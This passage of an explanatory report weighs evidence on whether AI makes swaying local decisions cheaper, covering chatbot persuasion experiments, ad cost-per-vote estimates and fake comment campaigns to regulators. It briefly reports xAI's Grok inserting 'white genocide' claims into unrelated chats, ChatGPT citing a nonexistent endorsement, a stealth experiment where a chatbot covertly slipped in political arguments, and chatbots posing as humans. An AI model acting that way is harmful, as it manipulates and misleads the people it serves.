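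Nobody knows how common such cases are. Transformer's reporter requested chatbot records from more than 120 local governments. Some refused, many were still searching, and Kingsland handed over all 1,974 of Spell's sessions.

### Data centres on the ballot

Data centre developers fared badly in local ballot measures in November 2026, which suggests that a decision is not cheap to sway just because it is local. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped or supported them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a proposal to require reviews of certain developments.

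Some margins were very large. In Trenton, Ohio, about 80% of voters approved a ban on facilities drawing more than 25 megawatts (Sanchez, 2026, *What the data center votes mean for public engagement*). To defeat the ban, opponents would have had to switch about 300 of every 1,000 votes from yes to no.

The vote was closer in Grove City, Ohio, where 55% chose to require public approval for large projects. If 20,000 people voted, about 1,000 voters switching sides would have changed the result. At $100 per switch, as in the earlier example of YouTube ads, this would have cost $100,000, a small sum for a company planning a large data centre. Developers probably could not have won for so little, because people who have already heard a lot about a local project and expect to live near it are likely to be much harder to persuade than the average viewer of an ad.

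The 41 measures are not a fair sample of local decisions about data centres. In a September count that Sanchez cites, 31 of 38 measures had qualified through citizen petitions, so most came from places where residents had already organised. Councils elsewhere may have approved projects that few people noticed.

Wealthy groups also had disappointing results in more prominent races. According to Transformer's analysis of the midterms, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favouring AI safety did well. The analysis also found that AI seemed to decide few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the national swing to the Democrats may partly explain these results.

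Organised local groups can fail too. In Chicago's 2024 school board elections, which coincided with the presidential election, the teachers' union and its affiliates spent $2.1 million, about three-quarters of their total, on candidates who lost. One of these candidates received more than $516,000 and came third out of four. These figures come from *Chicago Teachers Union spends $2.1M on losing school board candidates*, published by the Illinois Policy Institute, a critic of the union. Losses like these don't prove the money had no effect, because groups often spend most on the races they are most afraid of losing.

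### Turnout and salience

Low turnout and low salience often go together, but they are different things. Turnout is the share of people who vote, while salience is how much attention the public pays to a decision. An election can have either one without the other:

| | Low salience | High salience |
|---|---|---|
| Off-cycle | A water district election in Nassau County | A Wisconsin city's vote on data centres in April 2026 |
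| On-cycle | A little-known school board race on a presidential ballot | The data centre measures of November 2026 |

High turnout in the midterm elections doesn't seem to explain why developers lost the data centre measures on the same ballot, since voters had also favoured limits in all six local measures decided earlier in the year. One of these, the April vote in Wisconsin, added hurdles for data centres, as Krawczyk reported in *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*. In Monterey Park, California, 88% of voters backed restrictions, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*. An outsider facing an angry public may gain little from a low-turnout date, since the people who still vote could be the angriest.

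Data centres had also become an issue well beyond the towns that voted on them. In a poll reported in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), 71% of people in Ohio supported a temporary ban on building new ones.

Public attention to an issue can change how a board or council decides it, even when the same members vote. In December 2025, commissioners in Palm Beach County, Florida, had a proposed data centre on their consent agenda, a list of routine items normally approved together without debate. Residents noticed and objected. The following July, after a meeting of more than 12 hours, the commissioners rejected the project 5–1.

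Members who ignore this pressure may lose their seats. Sanchez reports that by early October 2026, people around the country had started 42 recall campaigns against 80 local officials over data centres. Such threats mean developers have to offer more to win a favourable vote. Before anyone noticed the Palm Beach project, its developer may not have needed to offer the commissioners anything.

In Martin and Venugopal's study, a language model identified roughly 300,000 separate items of business in recordings of council meetings. Lobbyists could use the same method to look for decisions that nobody is watching, but so could residents or local reporters who want to monitor them.

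## Experiments on persuading voters, with and without AI

A campaign that doesn't pay voters and has no loyal group to bring to the polls has to change people's minds, which is very hard in American general elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted some randomly chosen voters, for example by canvassing or mail, and left others alone. The best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Exceptions were rare. Some campaigns persuaded people by reaching them long before the election, but the effect faded.

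If *e* in the price formula is zero, no amount of spending wins a vote, so using AI to make each contact cheaper doesn't help. Field experiments struggle to detect very small effects, so the true effect may be slightly above zero. But if a contact cost $2 and the campaign gained one net vote per 2,000 contacts, that vote would still cost $4,000.

### Advertising for different offices

Television advertising seems to do somewhat better, and its effect depends heavily on the office. Political scientists compared ads with results in more than 4,500 American races between 2000 and 2018. Campaigns may advertise most where they already expect to do well, which would make ads look more effective than they are. So the researchers also compared neighbouring counties in the same state but different television markets, which tend to be alike except that their residents may see very different numbers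 of ads.

The table shows how much a candidate gains from airing 100 more ads than the opponent in the last two months of a campaign. The ranges cover estimates that use either all counties or only neighbouring ones.

| Office | Gain in vote share (percentage points) | Estimated cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| President | About 0.02 | $365 |
| US Senate | 0.04–0.06 | $200 |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 | $125 |
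| US House | 0.08–0.09 | – |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 | – |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 | – |

An ad for a state treasurer candidate thus shifts vote share up to 19 times as much as an ad for a presidential candidate. The gap is smaller over a whole campaign because treasurer candidates air far fewer ads. Going from an extreme disadvantage in advertising to an extreme advantage shifted the vote by about 0.5 percentage points in presidential races and 1.5 points in treasurer races.

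The most likely reason is that voters know less about candidates for lesser offices. In national surveys, almost everyone could rate the presidential candidates, but 20–40% couldn't rate candidates for the House or Senate. In the neighbouring counties, ads for a party's presidential candidate didn't help its other candidates on the same ballot, as they should have if ads worked mainly by getting the party's supporters to vote.

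At $200 per vote, a Senate candidate who outspent the opponent by $2 million would gain about 10,000 votes, enough to change the result of several recent races. However, opponents usually match each other's advertising, so candidates seldom get such an advantage. The cost estimates also come from broadcast television advertising before 2019, but they are still a useful check on survey estimates because they are based on actual votes.

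### Conversations with chatbots

Chatbots have much larger effects than this in experiments. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk with a chatbot that argued for one side in a real election. Their four trials covered the 2024 US presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs the same year, and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. In all four, conversations of only three to five rounds changed preferences and voting intentions by more than political ads usually do, and about a third of the effect remained over a month later.

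In the American presidential trial, which had more than 2,000 participants, about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a scale from 0 to 100 (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). This doesn't mean that 3.9% of them switched their votes. Someone who moved from 10 to 14 would almost certainly still vote for Trump. In a trial described in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), nearly 20% of Trump supporters reduced their support after talking with a chatbot, but that doesn't necessarily mean they changed their votes either. Lin's participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would be the same in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

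AI models become more persuasive as they get larger, but slowly. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models in over 91,000 conversations with nearly 77,000 people about 707 political issues. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that a tenfold increase in a model's computing power raised its effect by about 1.6 percentage points. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would add only about 3.2 points.

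In December 2024, Chen and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the effect shrank to about 5 points after five weeks. A later experiment with a newer model and ordinary 30- to 60-second ads also found no consistent advantage for the chatbot.

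By August 2025 this had changed. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested four newer models on almost 13,000 people. On immigration, conversations with the models raised support by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a short video. On the minimum wage, the models moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an ad. The researchers took the ad estimate from their earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the participants.

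Part of this advantage may come from longer exposure, since the median conversation included 614 words from the chatbot, which most people take longer to read than a 60-second ad takes to watch. The researchers measured opinions only immediately afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show whether the chatbots' lead lasts.

In November 2025, they had four then-current models argue for and against each policy. The average effect ranged from 11.8 points for xAI's Grok 4 to 18.7 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hackenburg's experiments had found that models persuaded best when told to rely on information, but this instruction had no overall benefit here. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive and OpenAI's GPT-5 much less so. A finding about how one model persuades may therefore not apply to another.

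### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026) compares conversations with AI to conversations with people. This is a stronger test than comparing them to ads, which can't answer questions. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

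The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the policies themselves, got about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
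|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI restricted to human length and speed | About 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The AI's advantage came mostly from how much it could write. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it only tied with the coached debaters. The restriction cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

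Across the human and AI groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether participants felt that their partner had lied was also almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong. A campaign therefore gains little from making its chatbot accurate, unless a false claim creates a scandal.

The researchers then gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Conversations with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. This is better evidence than a survey answer because the money was real, but giving away a small bonus is very different from changing one's vote.

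Most of these effects had disappeared in a follow-up five to ten months later. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also vanished. A campaign would therefore have to hold its conversations close to the election or keep repeating them, but these experiments didn't test whether repetition works.

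### A chatbot in a Wisconsin election

Campaigns have started using chatbots without waiting for such tests. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, the group Defend Our Courts texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. The texts supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, and invited people to ask an AI assistant questions. Just over 10,000 people replied, or about one in 110, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

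Taylor won easily, but her win doesn't show whether the chatbot changed any votes. Wisconsin Public Radio reported no comparison with similar voters who got no texts. If each conversation had raised the chance of a vote for Taylor by five percentage points, the 10,000 conversations would have won her about 500 votes. The text itself might also have influenced some of the million people who didn't reply, as any campaign message might.

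Another company's figures suggest a similar limit. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told reporters that 5–10% of people respond to its AI texts and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more messages, according to WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. At those rates, texting 100,000 people would lead to 500 to 2,000 conversations of that length. The firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts.

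OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026) reported in July that it is hard to establish how many campaigns text voters this way. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin chatbot, had worked on ten campaigns in 2025 and about fifty so far in 2026. It also tells campaigns which questions and frustrations come up most often, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. That information might be useful to campaigns even if the chatbot changed no votes.

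A campaign that is open about its aims may also annoy people. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment on campaign outreach, half the descriptions said the campaign wanted to inform people and half said it wanted to persuade them. People in both countries judged persuasive outreach less acceptable and a greater threat to their freedom to form opinions, whether a human or a chatbot would carry it out. They also disliked the use of chatbots even when the aim was only to inform.

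Yet admitting that a chatbot is an AI doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. In the immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues, some chatbots posed as humans and others identified themselves as AI, but their effects were indistinguishable. So disclosing its use of AI may hurt a campaign mainly by damaging its reputation.

### Calculating the cost per net vote

Chen and colleagues arrived at $100 per net vote for ads by assuming that 1% of the five-point lasting effect of the video on college tuition would survive outside a survey:

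```
cost of one view:       $50 ÷ 1,000   = $0.05
effect of one view:     5% × 1%       = 0.0005
cost per net vote:      $0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100
```

The $50 reflects prices during the 2024 election. Google's own figures were much lower, at $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views. At those prices, a net vote would cost about $5 to $16.

For chatbots, the researchers measured what it costs to get someone to talk. They spent $199.74 on Meta ads inviting people to chat and got 55 conversations, or $3.63 each. Running the AI cost about five cents more per conversation. They assumed that a conversation would have the same five-point lasting effect as in the survey:

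```
cost of one conversation:   $3.63 + $0.05 = $3.68
effect of one conversation: 5%            = 0.05
cost per net vote:          $3.68 ÷ 0.05  = $74
```

A second set of ads, which offered people $1 to chat, lowered the cost to $2.64 per conversation and $53 per net vote. Recruiting people through Prolific, a website where they take surveys for pay, cost $2.39 per conversation and $48 per net vote.

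If the AI had been free, the $74 would have fallen by only a dollar. A better model could help more, because doubling the effect of a conversation would halve the cost per net vote.

The estimate also counts conversations in which the user made only one statement, whereas people in the survey experiments typically wrote four messages. Of the 102 people who talked to the chatbot for a $1 reward, 73 made at least two statements. Counting only those 73 raises the cost per net vote from $53 to about $73.

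### The same discount for both

The comparison between $100 for ads and $48 to $74 for chatbots depends on discounting the ads' effect but not the chatbots'. The researchers chose 1% for ads because it was the lowest answer from the 12 experts they surveyed. The median answer was 14% and the highest was 60%. The table applies the same discount to both methods.

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Ads, cost per net vote | Chatbots, cost per net vote |
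|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,800–$7,400 |
| 14% | $7 | $340–$530 |
| 60% | $1.70 | $80–$120 |
| 100% | $1 | $48–$74 |

Chen and colleagues compared the ads in the top row with the chatbots in the bottom row. Within any row, chatbots cost 48 to 74 times as much as ads, because a conversation costs that much more than an ad view and the researchers assumed that both have the same effect on people who take part. Even if chatbots keep their full survey effect, they are no longer cheaper once ads keep more than about 2% of theirs.

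The effect of chatbots may deserve a smaller discount than the effect of ads, because people can ignore a video that plays before the one they want to watch, but someone who answers a chatbot is giving it at least some attention. But people who volunteer for a political conversation may be unusual. The researchers noticed that participants from Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than people who came through Meta, and acknowledged that they might have overstated its effect. The right discount for chatbots is probably between zero and the discount for ads, and only a field experiment could measure it.

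AI's progress since then doesn't close this gap. The comparison most favourable to chatbots was on the minimum wage, where the models that Chen, Kalla and Le tested in August 2025 were about 2.3 times as persuasive as an ad. If that ratio held over time, the chatbots' cost in the 14% row would fall to about $150 to $230 per net vote, still at least 20 times the cost of ads.

The $7 figure for ads is not a believable price for a vote either, since estimates based on election results put the cost at $125 in races for governor and $365 in presidential races. The gap is partly because the survey measured opinions about college tuition, which are easier to change than the choice of a president. Advertisers in real elections also face opponents who advertise back. If very little of a survey effect survives in such a contest, the 1% assumption for ads may be about right, but a chatbot whose effect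 shrank as much would then cost thousands of dollars per net vote.

These figures therefore show that a conversation is worth paying for only if it keeps far more of its effect than an ad does. They don't show that AI has made persuading voters cheaper.

### How few people will talk

A campaign that accepted the higher price would soon have trouble finding more people willing to chat. In the trial that offered $1 to chat, 8,253 people saw the ad and 73 of them, or one in 113, had a conversation of at least two statements. This is close to the reply rate in Wisconsin, although the campaign there used text messages instead of paid ads with a reward.

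At the same rate, showing the ad to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations. If each conversation raised the chance of winning a supporter by five percentage points, the campaign would gain 57,000 votes. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes.

The chatbot campaign's 57,000 votes exceed the 21,000 that a month of YouTube ads would win from 42 million viewers, but again only the YouTube estimate has been discounted. If 14% of the survey effect remains for both methods, the chatbot campaign gains about 8,000 votes and the YouTube campaign about 294,000. The chatbot ads may also have drawn an unusually good response because a university ran them, and people tend to respond more to universities than to other sponsors.

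Text messages have the same problem. If a text costs three cents and one in 110 gets a reply, each conversation costs $3.30, nearly as much as one from Meta's ads. Most people who reply also won't stay for the 14 minutes that the typical participant spent talking with the AI in the contest against experts. A campaign in a small electorate needs few conversations, so it may avoid the limit on how many it can get, but it still has to pay for each reply.

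### People who already use chatbots

All these costs apply to a campaign that has to persuade people to start a conversation, but many people already talk to chatbots for their own reasons. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025, and use has grown since. A company that runs a chatbot could slip political arguments into its answers without paying for exposure. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball.

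Velez and colleagues tested a subtler version of this in an eight-week experiment. They estimated that in a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, eight weeks of stealth persuasion would have moved the vote by about one percentage point, with a margin of error that includes zero, while one open conversation would have moved it by 21 points.

One reason is that the chatbot seldom had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations with the stealth group, even though the researchers had chosen a subject that connects easily to everyday questions about work and money. Other political subjects would have given it fewer opportunities, since immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations on the platform and abortion in 0.04%.

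But the argument's rarity explains only part of the difference. Among people who saw the argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was still only about a fifth as large as that of an open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the argument saw it more than twice as often as others but were no more persuaded. The stealth chatbot typically used 54 words of a conversation to discuss basic income, compared with 212 in the open version. A passing remark evidently persuades much less than a sustained argument, even when repeated.

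A small effect could still matter if it reaches enough people. If a chatbot moved one in a hundred of 20 million voters, it would change 200,000 votes, more than the 115,000 switches in Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania that would have reversed the 2024 presidential election. But the 200,000 votes would be spread across the country, so only a fraction would be in those three states. Velez and colleagues also expect smaller effects in a prominent election, where people have firmer views than on basic income.

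The company would also risk losing customers. Participants in the stealth group were more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. These differences were small, about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and participants didn't use the chatbot less during the experiment. But the researchers were paying them to use it, and real customers could leave. A chatbot that argued more forcefully would probably win more votes but also lose the company more customers.

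An outside campaign can't change a chatbot's instructions unless the company cooperates, but it might try to influence the websites and other sources that chatbots draw on. Velez and colleagues call this a growing concern and think its effects could be larger than those they measured, but they didn't test it.

Either method would have its best chance with people who bring up an election themselves, but such conversations are still rare. In an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, about 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and users asked for a recommendation on how to vote in only about 0.01%, or some 25 conversations. Many of the people who raise politics probably follow it closely and are hard to persuade.

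The evidence from television ads suggests that voters are easiest to sway when they don't know the candidates, as in a race for state treasurer between two unfamiliar names. If these voters ask a chatbot, they may have little else to go on, and it can mislead them even if nobody intends it to. KSL reports that in 2024 the political consultant Matt Lusty asked ChatGPT whom he should vote for as a "MAGA Republican", and it recommended a candidate because of an endorsement from Donald Trump that the candidate didn't have.

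## Trials and cases of machine-written messages to officials

A campaign that can't change many voters' minds may instead try to convince an official that voters already agree with it. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner explain in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that politicians have long treated letters as evidence of public concern because writing one takes effort. In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, asks how a mayor can know what matters to the public if AI reduces the effort of writing to zero.

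A simple example shows how much information an official could lose. Suppose that one issue in ten makes the public angry, and that real anger always produces 500 letters. On the other issues, an organised campaign produces 500 letters 1% of the time while letters are expensive, and 30% of the time once they are cheap. By Bayes' rule, the chance that 500 letters reflect real anger is

```
letters are expensive:  0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.92
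letters are cheap:      0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30) = 0.27
```

An official who notices the change will give less weight to the number of letters, and sending them will then achieve little. Cheap letters therefore help a campaign most while officials still trust them.

### Two early experiments

In 2020, Kreps and Kriner tested whether state legislators would treat AI-written letters as real ones. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control, policing and taxes. GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model, wrote more letters using these as examples. The researchers sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators and counted the replies, reasoning that a busy office wouldn't answer a message that looked automated.

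Legislators answered 17.3% of the letters written by people and 15.4% of those written by AI, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023). Reply rates were nearly identical on gun control and health, but slightly lower for the AI letters on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. With roughly 16,000 letters of each kind, the overall gap probably isn't due to chance, but a sender could make up for it by sending about 12% more AI letters.

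Mistakes sometimes revealed that AI had written a letter. One letter signed "Rebecca Johnson" described its author as a single father, and the legislator who received it wrote back to ask about the name.

The human letters didn't come from real constituents either, since students wrote them on request. Legislators answered about one in six of these letters, so it was possible to deceive them this way before language models could write a convincing letter. A legislator can also thank someone for writing and then ignore the letter, so a reply doesn't show that the letter affected a vote.

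Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes a test on a federal agency in October 2019. The agency was collecting public comments online about Idaho's request to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance to people with low incomes. Weiss trained the smallest version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, on earlier comments. His program then submitted 1,001 generated comments over four days. He stopped when these made up more than half of the 1,810 comments on the site, and then withdrew the generated ones.

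Weiss also gave 108 online workers some practice at spotting the generated comments, then tested them. They classified comments correctly 49.63% of the time, no better than guessing.

Weiss's 1,001 comments outnumbered the rest because other people had submitted just 809. Outnumbering the real commenters is easiest on obscure proposals, but it may not achieve much, because a federal agency has to consider the relevant arguments in the comments and doesn't have to follow the majority. Courts had already blocked changes to Medicaid in three states where officials had failed to consider relevant objections. One well-argued comment could therefore matter more than a thousand short ones. Weiss showed that the website would accept his comments, but not that they would have affected the decision.

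Both experiments used models that are now several generations old. Current models make fewer mistakes like the one about Rebecca Johnson, so the 2020 reply rates probably understate how well AI letters would do today. In the 2026 experiments, chatbots led people to sign real petitions, which suggests that a campaign could also use AI to recruit real supporters instead of inventing them. Most of the other recent evidence comes from actual campaigns.

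### The price of a fake comment in 2017

In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, a set of rules that barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. It received more than 22 million. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. An industry group called Broadband for America had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fakes, according to Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*. The cost per comment was therefore

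```
$4.2 million ÷ 8.5 million = $0.49
```

The campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress. If the same $4.2 million also paid for the letters, the cost falls to about 47 cents per message.

Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) explains that the group hired six companies to collect comments from the public by offering prizes such as gift cards. The companies instead made up the comments and signed them with real people's names without permission. The industry therefore paid the 49 cents for comments that were supposed to be genuine, and making them up presumably cost less.

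Three of the companies agreed to pay $4.4 million in fines. The fines and the original spending together come to about $1 per comment, but the broadband group didn't have to pay the fines. The Attorney General found no evidence that its members had direct knowledge of the fraud, and concluded that they hadn't broken New York law. A sponsor who hires others to do the work and asks few questions may face a very small expected penalty.

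A 19-year-old student used software to submit 7.7 million fake comments in favour of net neutrality, probably for almost nothing. Fake comments were already so cheap before language models that AI can't save a campaign much money on writing them.

AI can make mass comment campaigns harder to detect. Kreps and Kriner note that only 6% of the comments to the FCC were unique, and that seven texts accounted for 38% of the total. Some campaigns varied their wording by swapping synonyms. A sentence with eight parts and three options for each part has 6,561 versions, but an analyst who compares enough of them can work out the template. A language model can write every comment from scratch, which leaves no template to find.

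The fake comments may not have changed the FCC's decision. Besides the student's 7.7 million fake comments supporting net neutrality, the Attorney General found another 1.6 million from an unknown source. Fake comments supporting the rules therefore outnumbered those from the industry's campaign by 9.3 million to 8.5 million, but the FCC still voted 3–2 for repeal. According to internal documents, the campaign aimed to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover", which would be most useful to him if he had already decided what to do.

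### The Southern California air board

Public comments may have mattered more in June 2025, when the Los Angeles air board rejected the rules on gas furnaces and water heaters. According to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*, manufacturers would have had to make zero-emission models 30% of their sales from 2027, 50% from 2029 and 90% by 2036. They would have paid $100 for each gas furnace and $50 for each gas water heater within the limits these targets set on gas sales, and $500 and $250 for each one above them.

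Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran an email campaign against the rules through CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C. that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas. He didn't answer when the Los Angeles Times asked who had paid for the campaign and how much it cost, according to the newspaper's investigation, which Government Technology republished. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people and generated over 20,000 messages, or about one for every 25 people contacted.

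The comment log that South Coast AQMD, the air district, keeps on its website includes two very large batches of letters against the rules. One, of 9,331 letters, arrived on 13 March 2025. The other, of 14,369, arrived on 3 June, three days before the vote. The log doesn't name an organiser, but the batches fit Klink's description of two rounds of outreach. Adding up the log's other batches shows how much these two changed the apparent balance of opinion:

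| Letters logged in batches | In support | In opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Two largest batches | 0 | 23,700 |
| All other batches | About 5,900 | About 2,700 |

Without the two largest batches, supporters would have outnumbered opponents by about two to one. With them, opponents led by more than four to one. (Supporters had organised too, and more than 1,500 of their letters came through the Sierra Club, an environmental group.)

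The emails made the district's staff suspicious. One email thanked Wayne Nastri, who runs the district, for opposing a rule that his own staff had written, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* Staff contacted 172 of the people named as senders, and five answered. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it.

Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the emails were false. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't, because people who discover that someone used their name have more reason to reply than people who remember writing.

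It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the emails. The Los Angeles Times originally described them as the product of an AI-powered platform. Clevinger has since denied that CiviClick used AI in this campaign, but confirmed that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club told Takemura that he was highly sceptical of the denial. The district analysed the emails' language and metadata and found them suspicious, but didn't conclude that AI had written them.

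AI authorship and false attribution are separate problems. A letter drafted by a chatbot still expresses a resident's opinion if the resident asked for it, approved it and sent it. If a campaign signs a stranger's name to a letter, the letter is false even if a person wrote every word. The industry's comments to the FCC were false in this way, without the use of a language model. In Los Angeles, three people have said that emails falsely used their names, but nobody has established that AI wrote the emails.

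Environmental and health groups asked California's Attorney General and the Los Angeles District Attorney to investigate the campaign, according to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI* (2026). The next month, 22 state and local elected officials asked the Attorney General and four district attorneys to investigate both this campaign and one in the Bay Area, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Takemura reported around March 2026 that no formal investigation had begun. No charges or court ruling seem to have become public by early December.

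### Whether the emails changed the vote

In a sponsored article in a campaign industry magazine, Klink took credit for the result and said CiviClick's platform "made the ultimate difference". In a later statement to the Los Angeles Times, he called the emails an important part of a larger effort. He said almost 40 local governments, nearly 100 business and community groups and a Democratic candidate for governor had opposed the rules. The first account promotes Klink and CiviClick more, which is a reason to trust it less.

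People inside the agency, who had less commercial interest in saying so, also thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision. They told the newspaper that an agenda item usually gets no more than a handful of comments. Two members of the agency's board, Janet Nguyen and Carlos Rodriguez, wrote in the Orange County Board of Supervisors statement that the agency's board hadn't rejected a rule backed by its staff in over 25 years.

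But these two members needed no persuading. They wrote that they had known immediately that their constituents opposed the rules, and that they had worked for months to "galvanize concern". If both voted no, as their statement implies, the emails changed the outcome only if they persuaded at least two of the other five opponents, or one if a tie would have let the rules pass.

Members gave other reasons for their doubts. Floodlight reports that they worried about costs to property owners and manufacturers and about whether the electric grid could carry the extra load. Patricia Lock Dawson, the mayor of Riverside, said that Californians were struggling and that she wished the plan were "more carrot than stick". These explanations don't rule out that the emails influenced members, since few politicians would admit that emails swayed their vote. But members could have heard the same objections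 from many other people.

More than 200 people spoke at the hearing. Nguyen and Rodriguez claimed that more than 250 had spoken out against the rules, but Floodlight describes testimony on both sides. Southern California Gas and its allies had also persuaded officials in dozens of cities to oppose the plan. At least 16 cities had written to the board before the first batch of mass emails arrived, though the log doesn't record which side each took. Several board members are mayors, councillors or county supervisors, and might care more about a neighbouring city's letter than about an email from a stranger.

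On the day of the vote, a federal prosecutor also threatened to sue. Members had reason to take the threat seriously, because two years earlier a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on natural gas in new buildings.

The emails probably helped the opponents, because they made opposition look far larger than support, but the rules might have failed even without them. Records of how the undecided members leaned before 13 March and after each batch of emails would be much better evidence than anyone's account after the vote.

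The campaign's cost is unknown. At the 2017 price of 49 cents per comment, 20,000 comments would have cost about $10,000. Klink's emails may have cost much more, because the work involved contacting half a million people and Clevinger called it "grueling". That estimate also leaves out the effort to win over cities and business groups, which may have been necessary to make the emails believable.

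### Campaigns that officials resisted

In Forsyth County, North Carolina, a similar campaign may have backfired. The energy company Williams wanted the county's seven commissioners to support an expansion of its Transco gas pipeline. In July 2025 the commissioners began receiving near-identical emails in favour of the expansion. By one commissioner's count, they eventually received 1,000 to 1,500. Two commissioners wrote back to some of the people named as senders, who said they hadn't sent anything. Some had never heard of Transco, according to Soraghan's *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* (2025).

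Williams denied the emails were fake and said residents had completed and sent them through a website. But a Williams employee told the commissioners that people had opted in "on a holistic basis of energy infrastructure". If so, some residents had agreed to support energy projects in general and had never seen the letter about this one. CiviClick, which delivered the emails, said it only provided the platform.

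The commissioners voted unanimously for a resolution that raised safety and environmental concerns and asked federal regulators to deny a permit unless they were resolved. One commissioner, Dan Besse, said the sloppy emails hadn't caused the result but hadn't helped. Commissioners in neighbouring Guilford County had already unanimously passed a milder resolution of concern, so Williams might have lost in Forsyth even without the emails. The county's vote had limited value because federal regulators decide whether to allow the pipeline.

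An industry association called the Common Sense Coalition used Speak4, another platform that advertises AI, to send emails against air pollution rules in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Sierra Club (2026). The Sierra Club supports the rules, so its account is not neutral. But Takemura reported that the San Francisco Chronicle separately found ten people who said they had never sent the comments in their names.

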